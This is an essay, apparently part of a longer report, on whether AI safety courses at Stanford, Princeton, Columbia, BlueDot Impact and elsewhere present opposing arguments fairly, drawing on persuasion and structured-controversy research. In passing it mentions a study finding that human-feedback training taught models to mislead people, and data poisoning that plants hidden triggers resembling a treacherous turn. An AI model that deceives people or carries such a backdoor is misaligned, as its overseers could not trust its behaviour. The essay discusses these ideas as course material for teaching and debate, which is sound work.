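The weakness is that students debate whether a paper is good rather than whether the course's main claim is true. One of the suggested papers reports that training on human feedback taught language models to mislead people. Either the critics or the proponents could win that debate by arguing only about whether the experiment had enough participants. Nobody would have to consider whether such behavior is likely to end in catastrophe, or whether people would catch it in time.

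The papers do cover some present harms. Students could debate a study of software that helps officials screen calls about child maltreatment, or a test of legal research tools that invent information. They could also propose other papers. Gallow's paper on power-seeking would suit the format because its claims are precise enough for critics and proponents to check.

The audience's scores are useful but easy to misread. A change in scores shows that one pair of students argued more persuasively, but a fluent speaker can be persuasive even with a weak case. The rules also let a student be a critic in both debates, so some students might never have to defend a paper they would rather attack.

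### A critical opening at Stanford

Max Lamparth, a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, created the university's introductory AI safety course, CS120. Its first session is called "What Does Safe AI Mean Anyways?" and the reading is *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, in which Dobbe and colleagues argue that technical work alone can't settle what counts as safe. Students therefore read this argument before they study the techniques. In the version Stanford (2025) describes, the fourth week has a session called "Needs for AI Safety Today: Beyond the Hype".

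Students at Stanford take a weekly quiz on the lectures and required readings. The quizzes include optional readings only if a lecture covered them. Students will therefore at least read a critic whose work is required, though a quiz can't show whether they could argue the critic's case.

Lamparth also brought in critics as guests. The 2025 schedule includes Deb Raji of Berkeley, who is known for research on auditing AI systems and holding their makers to account. It also includes two speakers from OpenAI on AI and mental health, an area where people already experience harm. Stanford (2024) lists a full session on the "Troubles of Anthropomorphizing AI", or treating AI as if it were a person, but the 2025 schedule has no session with that title.

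The syllabus points out that white men in rich countries wrote much of the recent literature on existential risk, and says that the staff deliberately chose work by a broader range of scholars. It asks students to consider how writers' social, economic and political positions influence their views. The question is fair, and present-harms critics often raise it. It can also become a way to avoid an argument, because students can't work out which step in Carlsmith's report is wrong from his background. They should ask the question about every writer and speaker, including critics who are selling books and guests who own shares in an AI company.

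Opening with a critique has the opposite problem to most AI safety courses, because students hear an objection before they have heard a good statement of the view it objects to. A title like "Beyond the Hype" also suggests in advance that some of the claims are exaggerated. A student could easily conclude that worries about catastrophe are only hype. To prevent this, the teacher could assign a careful first-hand argument for the risk in the same week, just as Ngo could have assigned Grace.

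*Your AI safety focus is downstream of your AGI timeline* is an essay by someone who had begun working through Lamparth's course alone. The writer describes the technical focus that Dobbe and colleagues criticize as narrow "from the authors' POV", so at least one reader recognized the opening text as one side of a dispute. The essay's title is a useful discussion topic. People who expect AGI in three years may well have different priorities from people who expect it in fifty, though the question of who decides what "safe" means does not depend on when AGI arrives.

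### Readings from other fields

Teaching AI safety in a philosophy department is another way to bring in outsiders. *I designed an AI safety course (for a philosophy department)* gives the syllabus of a fall 2023 course that combined philosophy, AI safety, and science and technology studies, which examines how societies make and use technology. The students' majors ranged from computer science to psychology.

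Some of the pairings work well. In the week on consciousness, students read David Chalmers on whether a language model could be conscious and Daniel Dennett, who argues that this is the wrong question. In the week on risky technologies, they read Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, and a chapter on risk and responsibility by Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology studies. Jasanoff's chapter isn't specifically about AI, so students have to work out for themselves how it applies, which is harder than reading a ready-made objection but probably teaches them more.

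But people in other fields don't necessarily disagree. In the week on whether we owe anything to the future, students read William MacAskill, Nick Bostrom and Joseph Carlsmith, all philosophers who think the long-term future matters a great deal. The present-harms critics' complaint about priority belongs in this week, and a text by one of them would have given students an opposing view to debate.

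The political scientist Henry Farrell includes a wider range of views in his draft syllabus on the political economy of AI, for master's students in international policy. It begins with "different stories" about how AI will change the world. Farrell assigns *AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology", as the Harvard course did, and adds an article he wrote with three colleagues, which treats large AI models as cultural and social technologies. The fourth reading, by the policy researcher Helen Toner, is about the unresolved debates. The two extra texts show students that they don't have to choose between Kokotajlo and Narayanan.

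Farrell's week on AGI presents opposing views even better. The readings include Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on the good that AI could do, and a paper by Yoshua Bengio and others on managing extreme risks. They also include Marc Andreessen's manifesto for faster technological progress and a chapter by the AI Now Institute criticizing the power of AI companies. Students read accelerationists and present-harms critics in their own words, which neither Hendrycks's textbook nor Ngo's core readings offer. Other weeks cover the energy, minerals and labor that AI depends on.

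Covering this many views leaves less room for depth. The syllabus contains almost nothing on how training shapes a model's goals, so students have no way to judge the dispute between Pope and Yudkowsky. The empirical optimists hardly appear. Students are also assigned four or five texts in most weeks, which is a lot to read carefully. A student could finish the course knowing who holds which opinion about AGI without being able to judge whose argument is better.

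### The opposing view in the last week

A student fellowship at Columbia read "AI as Normal Technology" in its final week, after seven weeks on the case for worry. According to a participant's notes in *CAIAC Papers Week 8*, the first two weeks covered why alignment is hard, the third covered the claim that "we're running out of time", and the next four covered ways to understand, control, supervise and test dangerous systems.

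Members read Narayanan and Kapoor's essay at the end of the fellowship, when they already had plenty of replies to it. Six of the eight reflections in the notes argue against it. One is that slow adoption doesn't help if the first AGI is misaligned. Another is that a hospital needs a system to work nearly every time, but an AI system trying to take over needs to succeed only once. These are good points, and Narayanan and Kapoor address both, but the fellowship had no further week for members to study their answers.

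The other reading for that meeting was about career opportunities in alignment, so members considered how to join the field alongside whether its main story might be wrong. The notes also list less money and talent for alignment as a disadvantage of slow AI progress, which has no bearing on whether progress will be slow.

One person's notes can't show that the timing caused any of this, and the same person might have rejected the essay in week 1. Assigning the essay late also has an advantage, because students know enough by then to test its claims. One compromise is to assign it in the first week and return to it in the last. Harvard's final session, on possible futures of AI, would have been a good place to reopen the September discussion.

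### What happens when a speaker raises objections

Many lecturers present opponents' main objections and answer them in a single session. This seems fair, and research on persuasion suggests that it is also a good way to win people over.

In a typical experiment, some people read or hear a one-sided message, which gives only the speaker's case, while others get a two-sided message, which also mentions objections. Researchers then compare how much the two groups agree with the speaker. In 1999, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe published a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many such studies. He separated two-sided messages that refute the objections from those that only mention them.

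O'Keefe's *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) reports that refuting objections persuaded people more than ignoring them (an average correlation of 0.08 across 42 studies), while mentioning objections without refuting them persuaded people less than ignoring them (−0.05 across 65 studies). O'Keefe also found that, outside advertising, speakers who refuted objections seemed more credible. *Testing a model of message sidedness* (Allen, Hale and colleagues, 1990) had already found the same order of persuasiveness in an experiment with 17 messages.

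These effects are small. If half of all listeners end up agreeing with the speaker, a correlation of 0.08 means that about 54 percent of those who heard the refutation agree, compared with 46 percent of those who heard only one side.

More recent work might seem to contradict even this. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, calculated the overall effect of two-sided messages from O'Keefe's data and got −0.002, which is practically nothing. But they combined 107 results, and 107 is 42 plus 65, so the gain from refuting objections and the loss from merely mentioning them cancel out. A simple average shows this:

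(42 × 0.08 + 65 × −0.05) / 107 ≈ 0.001

O'Keefe and Hoeken estimated the range in which the effect would fall in 95 percent of similar studies. For all two-sided messages together, it ran from −0.28 to 0.27. Across the 30 kinds of message choice they reviewed, they also calculated 93 such ranges, each for results under one particular condition, and 90 of those still included both gains and losses. So refuting objections helps a speaker on average, but it isn't certain to help in any particular lecture.

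The experiments also compared single messages, whereas a course lasts for weeks and students can look up what the opponents wrote. None of this research tested AI safety courses. It does show that answering objections is no evidence of neutrality, because a lecturer who only wanted to convert the class would have reason to do the same. This isn't a problem when the question is settled, but a lecturer who always replies last can make an open question, such as whether people will keep control of AI, look settled too.

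It makes more sense for a lecturer to present the objections, the course's replies and the opponents' responses than to leave the objections unanswered. Unanswered objections would probably make students slightly less inclined to accept the course's claim, and students would also miss some good replies. The dispute over slow adoption at Harvard needed one more round of argument.

According to *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct*, people who think hard about a message respond more to the quality of its arguments, and they think harder when the topic affects them personally. Students deciding whether to change careers have a personal reason to think hard. Lecturers with strong arguments therefore have reason to encourage this, while those who rely on refuting a strawman are likely to be less persuasive when students think carefully.

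### Making students argue both sides

Structured academic controversy, which its developers also call constructive controversy, is a classroom method in which students argue for a position and then for its opposite. Johnson, Johnson and Smith (2000), in *Constructive Controversy*, describe how it works with groups of four, each divided into two pairs:

1. Each pair prepares the best case it can for the side the teacher gives it.
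2. The pairs present their cases, and each pair takes notes on the other's.
3. They argue freely, attack the other side's evidence and defend their own.
4. They swap sides, and each pair makes the best case for the position it has just been attacking.
5. They stop advocating, look for a conclusion that all four can accept, and write a joint report. Each student then takes a test on both positions.

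Johnson and colleagues compared this method with debate, "concurrence-seeking" and individual study. In a debate, students argue for different positions and a judge decides who did best. In concurrence-seeking, a group avoids disagreement and quickly settles on a compromise. The table gives the average advantage of structured controversy in standard deviations, with the number of studies in brackets.

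| Outcome | Compared with debate | Compared with quick compromise | Compared with studying alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement and quality of decisions | 0.40 (6) | 0.68 (15) | 0.87 (19) |
| Reasoning | 1.35 (1) | 0.62 (2) | 0.90 (15) |
| Understanding other perspectives | 0.22 (2) | 0.91 (9) | 0.86 (1) |
| Motivation to learn more | 0.45 (5) | 0.75 (12) | 0.71 (4) |
| Liking for the other students | 0.72 (6) | 0.24 (8) | 0.81 (3) |

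An advantage of 0.40 means that the average student in a structured controversy would do better than about 66 percent of students in a debate. The average student in a structured controversy would also do better than about 81 percent of students studying alone. These are large effects for a change in teaching method, and far larger than any in the research on two-sided messages. However, the table mostly measures how much students learn, while O'Keefe's correlations measure whether listeners agree with the speaker.

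One reason for caution is that the people who developed the method also ran many of the studies and summarized the results. Another is that some of the averages rest on very few studies. The most relevant average here, the advantage over debate in understanding other perspectives, comes from two studies with quite different results. *Energizing Learning* (2009), a later review of the method, also reports benefits, but two of the developers wrote it. There is good reason to prefer structured controversy to a quick compromise or to reading alone, but much less evidence that Princeton should give up its debates. Princeton could get some of the benefit by having the critics and proponents switch sides halfway through.

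According to Johnson and colleagues, the method fails in competitive settings, where students tend to reject both the opposing ideas and the people who present them. It also fails when students can't criticize an idea without suggesting that the person who holds it is incompetent. This is a danger in AI safety, where some people on each side think the other is foolish or has sold out. Teachers should be careful with before-and-after votes, because students who want to win may stop listening.

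### Running a session on objections

A teacher with one free class session could use it for a structured controversy on whether ordinary institutions can keep advanced AI under control. One pair of students would prepare with the section on control in "AI as Normal Technology", and the other with the AI Futures Project's reply, "AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology". The pairs would then swap sides, so every student would have to use both texts, each written by people who believe what it argues. The teacher could correct factual mistakes but would not need to answer the objections.

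Students have to prepare before the meeting. At Harvard, they already did the reading beforehand, so the rest would fit into one long class. The MIT group assigns no work outside its meetings, so its facilitators would need short extracts or a second dinner meeting.

The question should be one that the evidence has not already settled, because otherwise the method would produce false balance, although Johnson and colleagues say that any topic with at least two identifiable sides will do. The question should also be narrow. "Is AI dangerous?" mixes up capability, misalignment, oversight and misuse, so the four students could spend the whole meeting talking about different things.

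The last step suits this subject least. It works well for one of Johnson and colleagues' examples, whether civil disobedience is good for a democracy, because a group can reasonably decide that the answer depends on the law and the protest. But whether a particular kind of training produces schemers is partly a question of fact, and one side may be entirely right. Four students under pressure to agree could settle on a moderate estimate of the risk just because it is in the middle. The teacher could let them report that they still disagree, as long as they can say which premise they dispute and what evidence would settle it.

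## Complaints of one-sidedness and what was changed

Since 2022, participants and readers have published complaints about several AI safety courses, and some of those courses later changed. The complaints did not necessarily cause the changes, because authors revise courses for many reasons and may have planned a revision before anyone complained.

In one clear case, a reader caused a change. Before the textbook, Hendrycks developed a course on machine learning (ML) safety, which the Center for AI Safety presented in *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course*. In the comments, a reader named Richard suggested adding a paper by Langosco and colleagues, the source of the experiment with the coin-collecting agent. The organizers thanked Richard and said they had added it. However, the paper supports the course's own argument. None of the complaints about missing arguments has such a complete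 record of a request, a change and a statement connecting them.

### Famous people's opinions in the ML Safety Course

*My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course* is a 2022 review by an engineer in the oil and gas industry who knew about industrial safety but had never worked in machine learning. The engineer praised the course's practical approach but criticized the chapter on existential risk for repeating earlier topics and giving famous people's opinions. The engineer had hoped the chapter would explain how today's systems might lead to a dangerous AGI, but found only one concrete example, AI weapons, and had more trouble seeing how a deceptive or persuasive system would cause an existential catastrophe.

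The reviewer wanted the course to give better arguments for its claim, not to include its opponents. But the complaint still bears on fairness, because students can dispute a step in an argument only if someone shows them the steps. If a lecturer says only that a famous scientist is worried, a student who doubts the claim can only respond by naming another famous scientist who isn't worried.

Thomas Woodside, who helped create parts of the course, replied that the section was incomplete and should be finished by the end of the fall. A commenter also understood that Hendrycks planned to add more arguments soon.

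The later version does contain more. Hendrycks's *AI Safety*, a recording of the whole course, lasts about eight and a half hours. The overview of existential risk takes only seven minutes and the lecture on possible hazards takes eight, but the lecture on AI and evolution that follows them takes 50 minutes, longer than any other except the one on machine ethics.

The evolution lecture argues that natural selection favors AI systems over humans. Natural selection requires only that individuals differ, that they pass on their traits, and that some traits lead to more copies than others. AI systems could meet all three conditions. If companies keep copying whichever systems win the most business, and systems that cut corners win more of it, later systems will cut more corners even if no developer wants that.

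Pope's objection to comparing training with evolution does not answer this argument, because his objection is about how training shapes one system and the lecture is about which systems companies keep. Narayanan and Kapoor do answer it, because they think badly controlled AI is bad for business, so companies would also favor systems they can control. Students could usefully debate which pressure is stronger, but none of the titles of the recording's 22 parts mentions objections.

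The new lecture probably wasn't a response to the review, because the announcement had already promised what seems to be the same lecture under an earlier name, "Risks from Human-AI Coevolution". Another promised lecture, on discouraging AI systems from seeking power, was due that fall and then in early 2023, but it isn't in the recording. So the section grew after the complaint, but mostly as Hendrycks had planned. According to the announcement, the final assignment encourages students to evaluate AI safety arguments for themselves, which is much easier when they can compare those arguments with a good opposing one.

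### Participants who wanted more disagreement

A participant in AGI Safety Fundamentals, the program built on Ngo's curriculum, later published notes saying they wished it "had more counter-arguments to classic AI risk". This complaint fits Ngo's core readings, none of which opposed the central concern. The participant also thought the content of some weeks was wrong for someone trying to assess the risk, who probably doesn't need to understand adversarial techniques for supervising AI systems. Even so, the participant felt better able to tell when prominent people disagreed.

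According to the notes, Stanford's AI group had "apparently" modified the curriculum to include more counterarguments, but the remark ends with a question mark. This is hearsay with no readings listed, so it doesn't show what the Stanford students read. It also isn't about Lamparth's CS120, a separate course with its own syllabus. If the rumor is true, a student group added counterarguments to its own copy of the curriculum without waiting for the main program. Any group that does this should publish its new list, since about 100 others were also teaching from copies.

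A reader made a sharper complaint about a course from the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative, which covers AI among other dangers. According to *Introducing the Existential Risks Introductory Course (ERIC)*, students begin with 62 pages of Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, which argues that we may be living in a uniquely dangerous time. Alternative approaches come in week seven of eight and include "Democratising Risk", in which Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticize the field for relying on a narrow set of values.

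The reader estimated that nearly all of the content, apart from just under half of that week, came from effective altruism and longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a moral priority. They asked whether the organizers wanted to introduce the field even-handedly or to recruit people. They wrote that recruiting might do more good through the careers people chose, but that it would narrow the readings and make the course worse.

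The same conflict exists in any course whose donors want more people to enter the field, because they have little reason to pay for arguments against entering it. This is a reason for suspicion, but neither it nor Maréchal's complaint that effective altruists put large sums into fellowships shows that donors influence what anyone reads. Showing that would require evidence that a grantmaker had asked for a reading or objected to one. Comparing courses is less conclusive. Farrell's syllabus has many more critics than Ngo's, for example, but Farrell is a political scientist teaching policy students, so funding is only one of several differences.

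### BlueDot's new session on objections

In April 2026, the page for the first unit of BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* course, *Racing to a Better Future*, had a course outline with no session on objections. By September, BlueDot had rewritten most of the outline.

| Unit | April 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Racing to a better future | What is at stake, competition, and the "Hugging Face incident" |
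| 2 | Technical trends, the intelligence explosion, and whether progress will accelerate further | What drives progress, what AI systems can do, and how progress could accelerate |
| 3 | Options on concentrated power, gradual disempowerment, pandemics and failing infrastructure | Loss of control, authoritarianism and biological misuse, then "Bring the arguments together" |
| 4 | Three layers of defense | The technical challenge, the transition and pacing, then "Examining the objections" and "Your assessment of the situation" |
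| 5 | Start contributing | Start contributing |

The order is promising because students hear objections and then make their own assessment before they plan how to contribute. Unlike the April outline, the September outline also gives loss of control its own session. Many skeptics dispute that part of the case, so their arguments matter more in the new version.

But the outline contains only titles, and "Examining the objections" is in a unit about strategy. The objections could be to the strategies, for example that slowing down would let China take the lead, and not to the claim that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. Someone choosing a course can check whether the session assigns any text that rejects one of the four premises or the priority of catastrophe.

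An earlier version of BlueDot Impact's first unit assigned two readings with critical-sounding titles, "In search of a dynamist vision for safe superhuman AI" and "It's practically impossible to run a big AI company ethically". The first looks for a better way to make very powerful AI safe, and the second criticizes the companies that build it. A student could agree with both without having read anyone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely.

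BlueDot has not publicly connected the new session to any complaint. BlueDot Impact's *Sitemap* (2026) lists its blog posts up to early June, and none of the titles announces a revision. The course page from December 2026 doesn't mention the session on objections. BlueDot rewrote much else at the same time, so the session may have been part of a general update.

The engineer's complaint about famous people would also apply to that course page. Under the heading "What leaders are saying", BlueDot Impact quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Ursula von der Leyen of the European Commission, Sundar Pichai of Google and David Sacks, whom it describes as the White House AI czar. Amodei predicts that AI could surpass almost all humans at almost everything shortly after 2027, and the other three warn of danger. The page is advertising, so it needn't meet the standard of a reading list, but one quotation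 from Melanie Mitchell would show applicants that informed people disagree.

BlueDot Impact handles doubt better in its governance course. In *Grappling with the Intelligence Explosion*, students read OpenAI's account of how it uses AI in its own work. The instructions warn that more code and more experiments don't automatically mean proportionately faster progress. They tell students to look for places where the work still has to wait for people or computing power, and to ask how the tasks were chosen, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would.

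The unit also introduces Michael Nielsen, who questions whether control is the right way to think about the problem. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the main danger from superintelligence is the power it would give people, whether or not a system goes rogue. He thinks that many people who find a rogue system implausible have mistakenly dismissed existential risk, and that much alignment work speeds progress toward catastrophic capabilities. His argument seriously challenges the field, but it gives students another reason to worry about catastrophe.

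A microbiologist in Nigeria who took *AGI Strategy* complained about a different omission. The participant liked the push to build something, but said many of the strategies assume strong institutions, reliable infrastructure and coordinated government. Many places have no wastewater system, for example, so nobody can monitor the sewage there for new diseases. Balancing the course with a skeptical reading such as "AI as Normal Technology" would not fix this, because Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals also rely on institutions and early-warning systems.

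### How a philosophy teacher responded to objections

Readers of *I designed an AI safety course (for a philosophy department)* raised the question of balance before the course began. One commenter, who expected to agree with the teacher at least 80 percent of the time, asked how far the course would acknowledge that some people disagree vigorously. Nearly all the required readings seemed to the commenter to come from one perspective. The commenter wanted students to be able to tell apart uncontroversial facts, views the teacher holds confidently but some colleagues might think crazy, and best guesses. A teacher can label claims in this way without changing the readings.

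Another commenter recommended including articles and tweets by Yann LeCun throughout the course, along with the *Nature* editorial on AI doomsday. A third, by contrast, wanted less material from effective altruism and more on technical alignment, forecasting and governance. The suggested additions included a report by Ajeya Cotra, who takes the risk of an AI takeover seriously, so they would have given the course more depth but not a wider range of opinions.

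Before teaching AI safety for the fourth time, Eleni Angelou of Queens College in New York wrote *Failure Modes of Teaching AI Safety*, a list of ways such a course can go wrong, most of which had not happened in Angelou's own classes. In one, students ask about sexist or racist algorithms and hint that AI ethics matters more than alignment. Angelou advises showing them that biased algorithms are a form of misalignment that is already happening, and that ethics and safety should not be set against each other.

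This would help students who think the two fields have nothing in common, but it doesn't answer those who think today's harms should come first. Some of those harms, such as police surveillance with accurate face recognition, occur even when a system works as its users intend. If a teacher treats the students' question as one about preventing failures, the students may never learn that Dobbe and colleagues have a developed argument behind it.

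Angelou also added the debate about pausing AI development, to help students who might otherwise conclude that alignment is hopeless. This gives students more policies to consider, but most people who want a pause already accept the danger. The course description for Angelou's *Phil 122, Queens College, City University of New York, Spring 2025* includes the "possibility and likelihood" of an intelligence explosion, which treats the question as open. The readings are on the university's internal site, so the public description doesn't show whether they now include LeCun.

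### The argument that students are already convinced

A course author might leave opponents out because the students have already made up their minds. BlueDot Impact's students often have, partly because of how it chooses them. BlueDot says in *Is the AGI strategy course right for you?* that it rejects more than half of applications and wants people who are already taking action. It tells applicants to ask themselves whether they will act on the course fully within six months. It sends people who haven't thought seriously about the risks to a two-hour online course first, and suggests other courses to people interested in biased hiring tools or measures of fairness.

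BlueDot is considerate to tell applicants this in advance, but a discussion group of six to eight people chosen this way probably won't include anyone who thinks extinction gets too much attention. If BlueDot then left out opposing texts because everyone agreed, it would be relying on agreement that its admissions process had helped create.

Students who are about to act also need the opposing case sooner. A lawyer considering a job change, for example, needs to read Narayanan and Kapoor before deciding.

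"Already convinced" can also mean several things. BlueDot expects applicants to doubt the AI companies' plans for AGI. Gebru could share that doubt and still reject the priority given to catastrophe, while Barak could share it and still think alignment is tractable. An applicant may therefore doubt the companies' plans without having a settled view on whether people will lose control of AI.

The announcement of the ML Safety Course says that most existing materials were written for readers unusually open to the idea of existential risk, and that machine-learning researchers shouldn't be assumed to share that openness. This is a good reason to include objections, because doubtful researchers will think of them anyway and notice if the lecturer avoids them.

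### Whether the technical content stands alone

One commenter on the engineer's review drew a different conclusion, saying that the ML Safety Course had two audiences, people already worried about existential risk and people interested only in the technical content. Emphasizing the risk might put off the second group, or make them think they had to believe in it before they could work on the technical problems. They might then be less likely to recommend the course, so fewer people would encounter the arguments about risk.

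The engineer replied that removing the chapter on existential risk might be better than quoting famous people without engaging with the arguments. This is a sensible standard, because a course that makes no claims about catastrophe doesn't need to answer people who doubt the risk. A lecture on making image-recognition systems harder to fool is useful even to someone who thinks all talk of extinction is nonsense.

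But the choice of technical topics also depends on the disputed claims, as Woodside's answers show. The engineer didn't understand what data poisoning had to do with deceptive AI. In data poisoning, someone plants misleading examples in the training data so that a model behaves normally until it meets a particular trigger. Woodside replied that this behavior may resemble a treacherous turn, so learning to detect one could help detect the other. The engineer also questioned the lecture on cyberdefense, and Woodside answered that someone might steal a responsible developer's model and use it irresponsibly, contributing to an existential catastrophe.

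Both lectures are worth giving even if those dangers are unlikely, because criminals can poison data and steal models for ordinary reasons. The disagreement affects how much time the topics deserve. An optimist might shorten the material on hidden triggers and spend longer on models that cheat at their tasks, while a present-harms critic might use that time to discuss who gets to deploy a system.

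The 18-minute lecture on balancing safety and capabilities is harder to separate from the debate. It advises researchers to look for work that improves safety without making AI more capable. The engineer wondered whether making image classifiers robust also made them more capable, and Woodside replied that robust models tend to be less accurate. That may settle the example, but the advice still assumes that more capable AI is more dangerous, which Narayanan and Kapoor dispute. A lecturer can teach data poisoning with only a passing mention of catastrophe, but needs to defend the reasons for telling researchers which projects to avoid.

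### Whether good criticism is scarce

The commenters on Angelou's syllabus gave another reason for leaving opponents out, that there was little good criticism to assign. One of them quoted a footnote from a review that Nielsen had published in 2023. Nielsen had found several works that made a case for extraordinary risks from superintelligence, but nothing of similar depth arguing that humanity knows how to deal with those risks. The footnote recommended three short pieces instead:

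- "Don't Fear the Terminator" (2019), by Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun;
- Grace's counterarguments (2022);
- "A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails" (2019), by David Krueger.

The commenter said the second and third pieces were by people close to AI safety who were playing devil's advocate. This is broadly accurate, since Krueger has taught on Barez's Oxford course and warned a Senate panel about extinction, and Grace thinks some of the gaps in the usual argument can be filled. Only the piece by Zador and LeCun would therefore suit a course that needs a first-hand source by a firm opponent.

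But an insider can still find a real gap. Bob's ability to order drinks from across the ocean depends on other people's work, and that is true no matter who points it out. In another comment on the thread, someone predicted that the strongest criticism would come from a person who argued that the world doesn't offer enough leverage for a superintelligence to become much more powerful than people. Grace, a colleague of the commenters, had already made much of that argument in 2022, in a piece on the list they were discussing.

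The list was also short because it covered only people who doubt the danger. "Stochastic Parrots" and the longer version of *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* were already two years old, and both offered a different account of what deserves attention. Nielsen wasn't looking for papers like these, because they don't argue that superintelligence would be safe, but a teacher could have assigned either one.

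One commenter said they wouldn't know what to do with bad opinions in a course except report them and perhaps have students reason about them, and feared that doing this too often would feel like gloating. The worry is reasonable, and it is a reason to choose critics carefully. Several arguments in Trötzmüller's interviews would feel like gloating if a course presented them this way.

A supporter on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that sponsors had offered very large sums for arguments that AI was not a big risk, and thought the offer had produced little of value by the time they cancelled it. Open Philanthropy was planning a similar competition, which the supporter expected to bring out any great arguments soon. A cancelled contest is weak evidence that good arguments don't exist, because people may have stopped writing when the money disappeared. A prize also attracts mainly people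 who want to persuade its sponsors, so Gebru, who objects to the whole movement's priorities, had little reason to enter.

Nielsen hoped that "someone insightful and imaginative" would fill the gap, and Narayanan and Kapoor's April 2025 essay largely does. By then Pope, Turner and Gallow had also published detailed objections to particular steps in the argument for catastrophe. The scarcity of such work, which partly excused a one-sided reading list in 2022, is a poor excuse for one from late 2026.

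Much of the criticism still appears in essays and blog posts, as Swoboda and colleagues observed. But Ngo assigned blog posts as core readings, and the MIT group assigns a video, so course authors evidently don't require academic publication from their own side.
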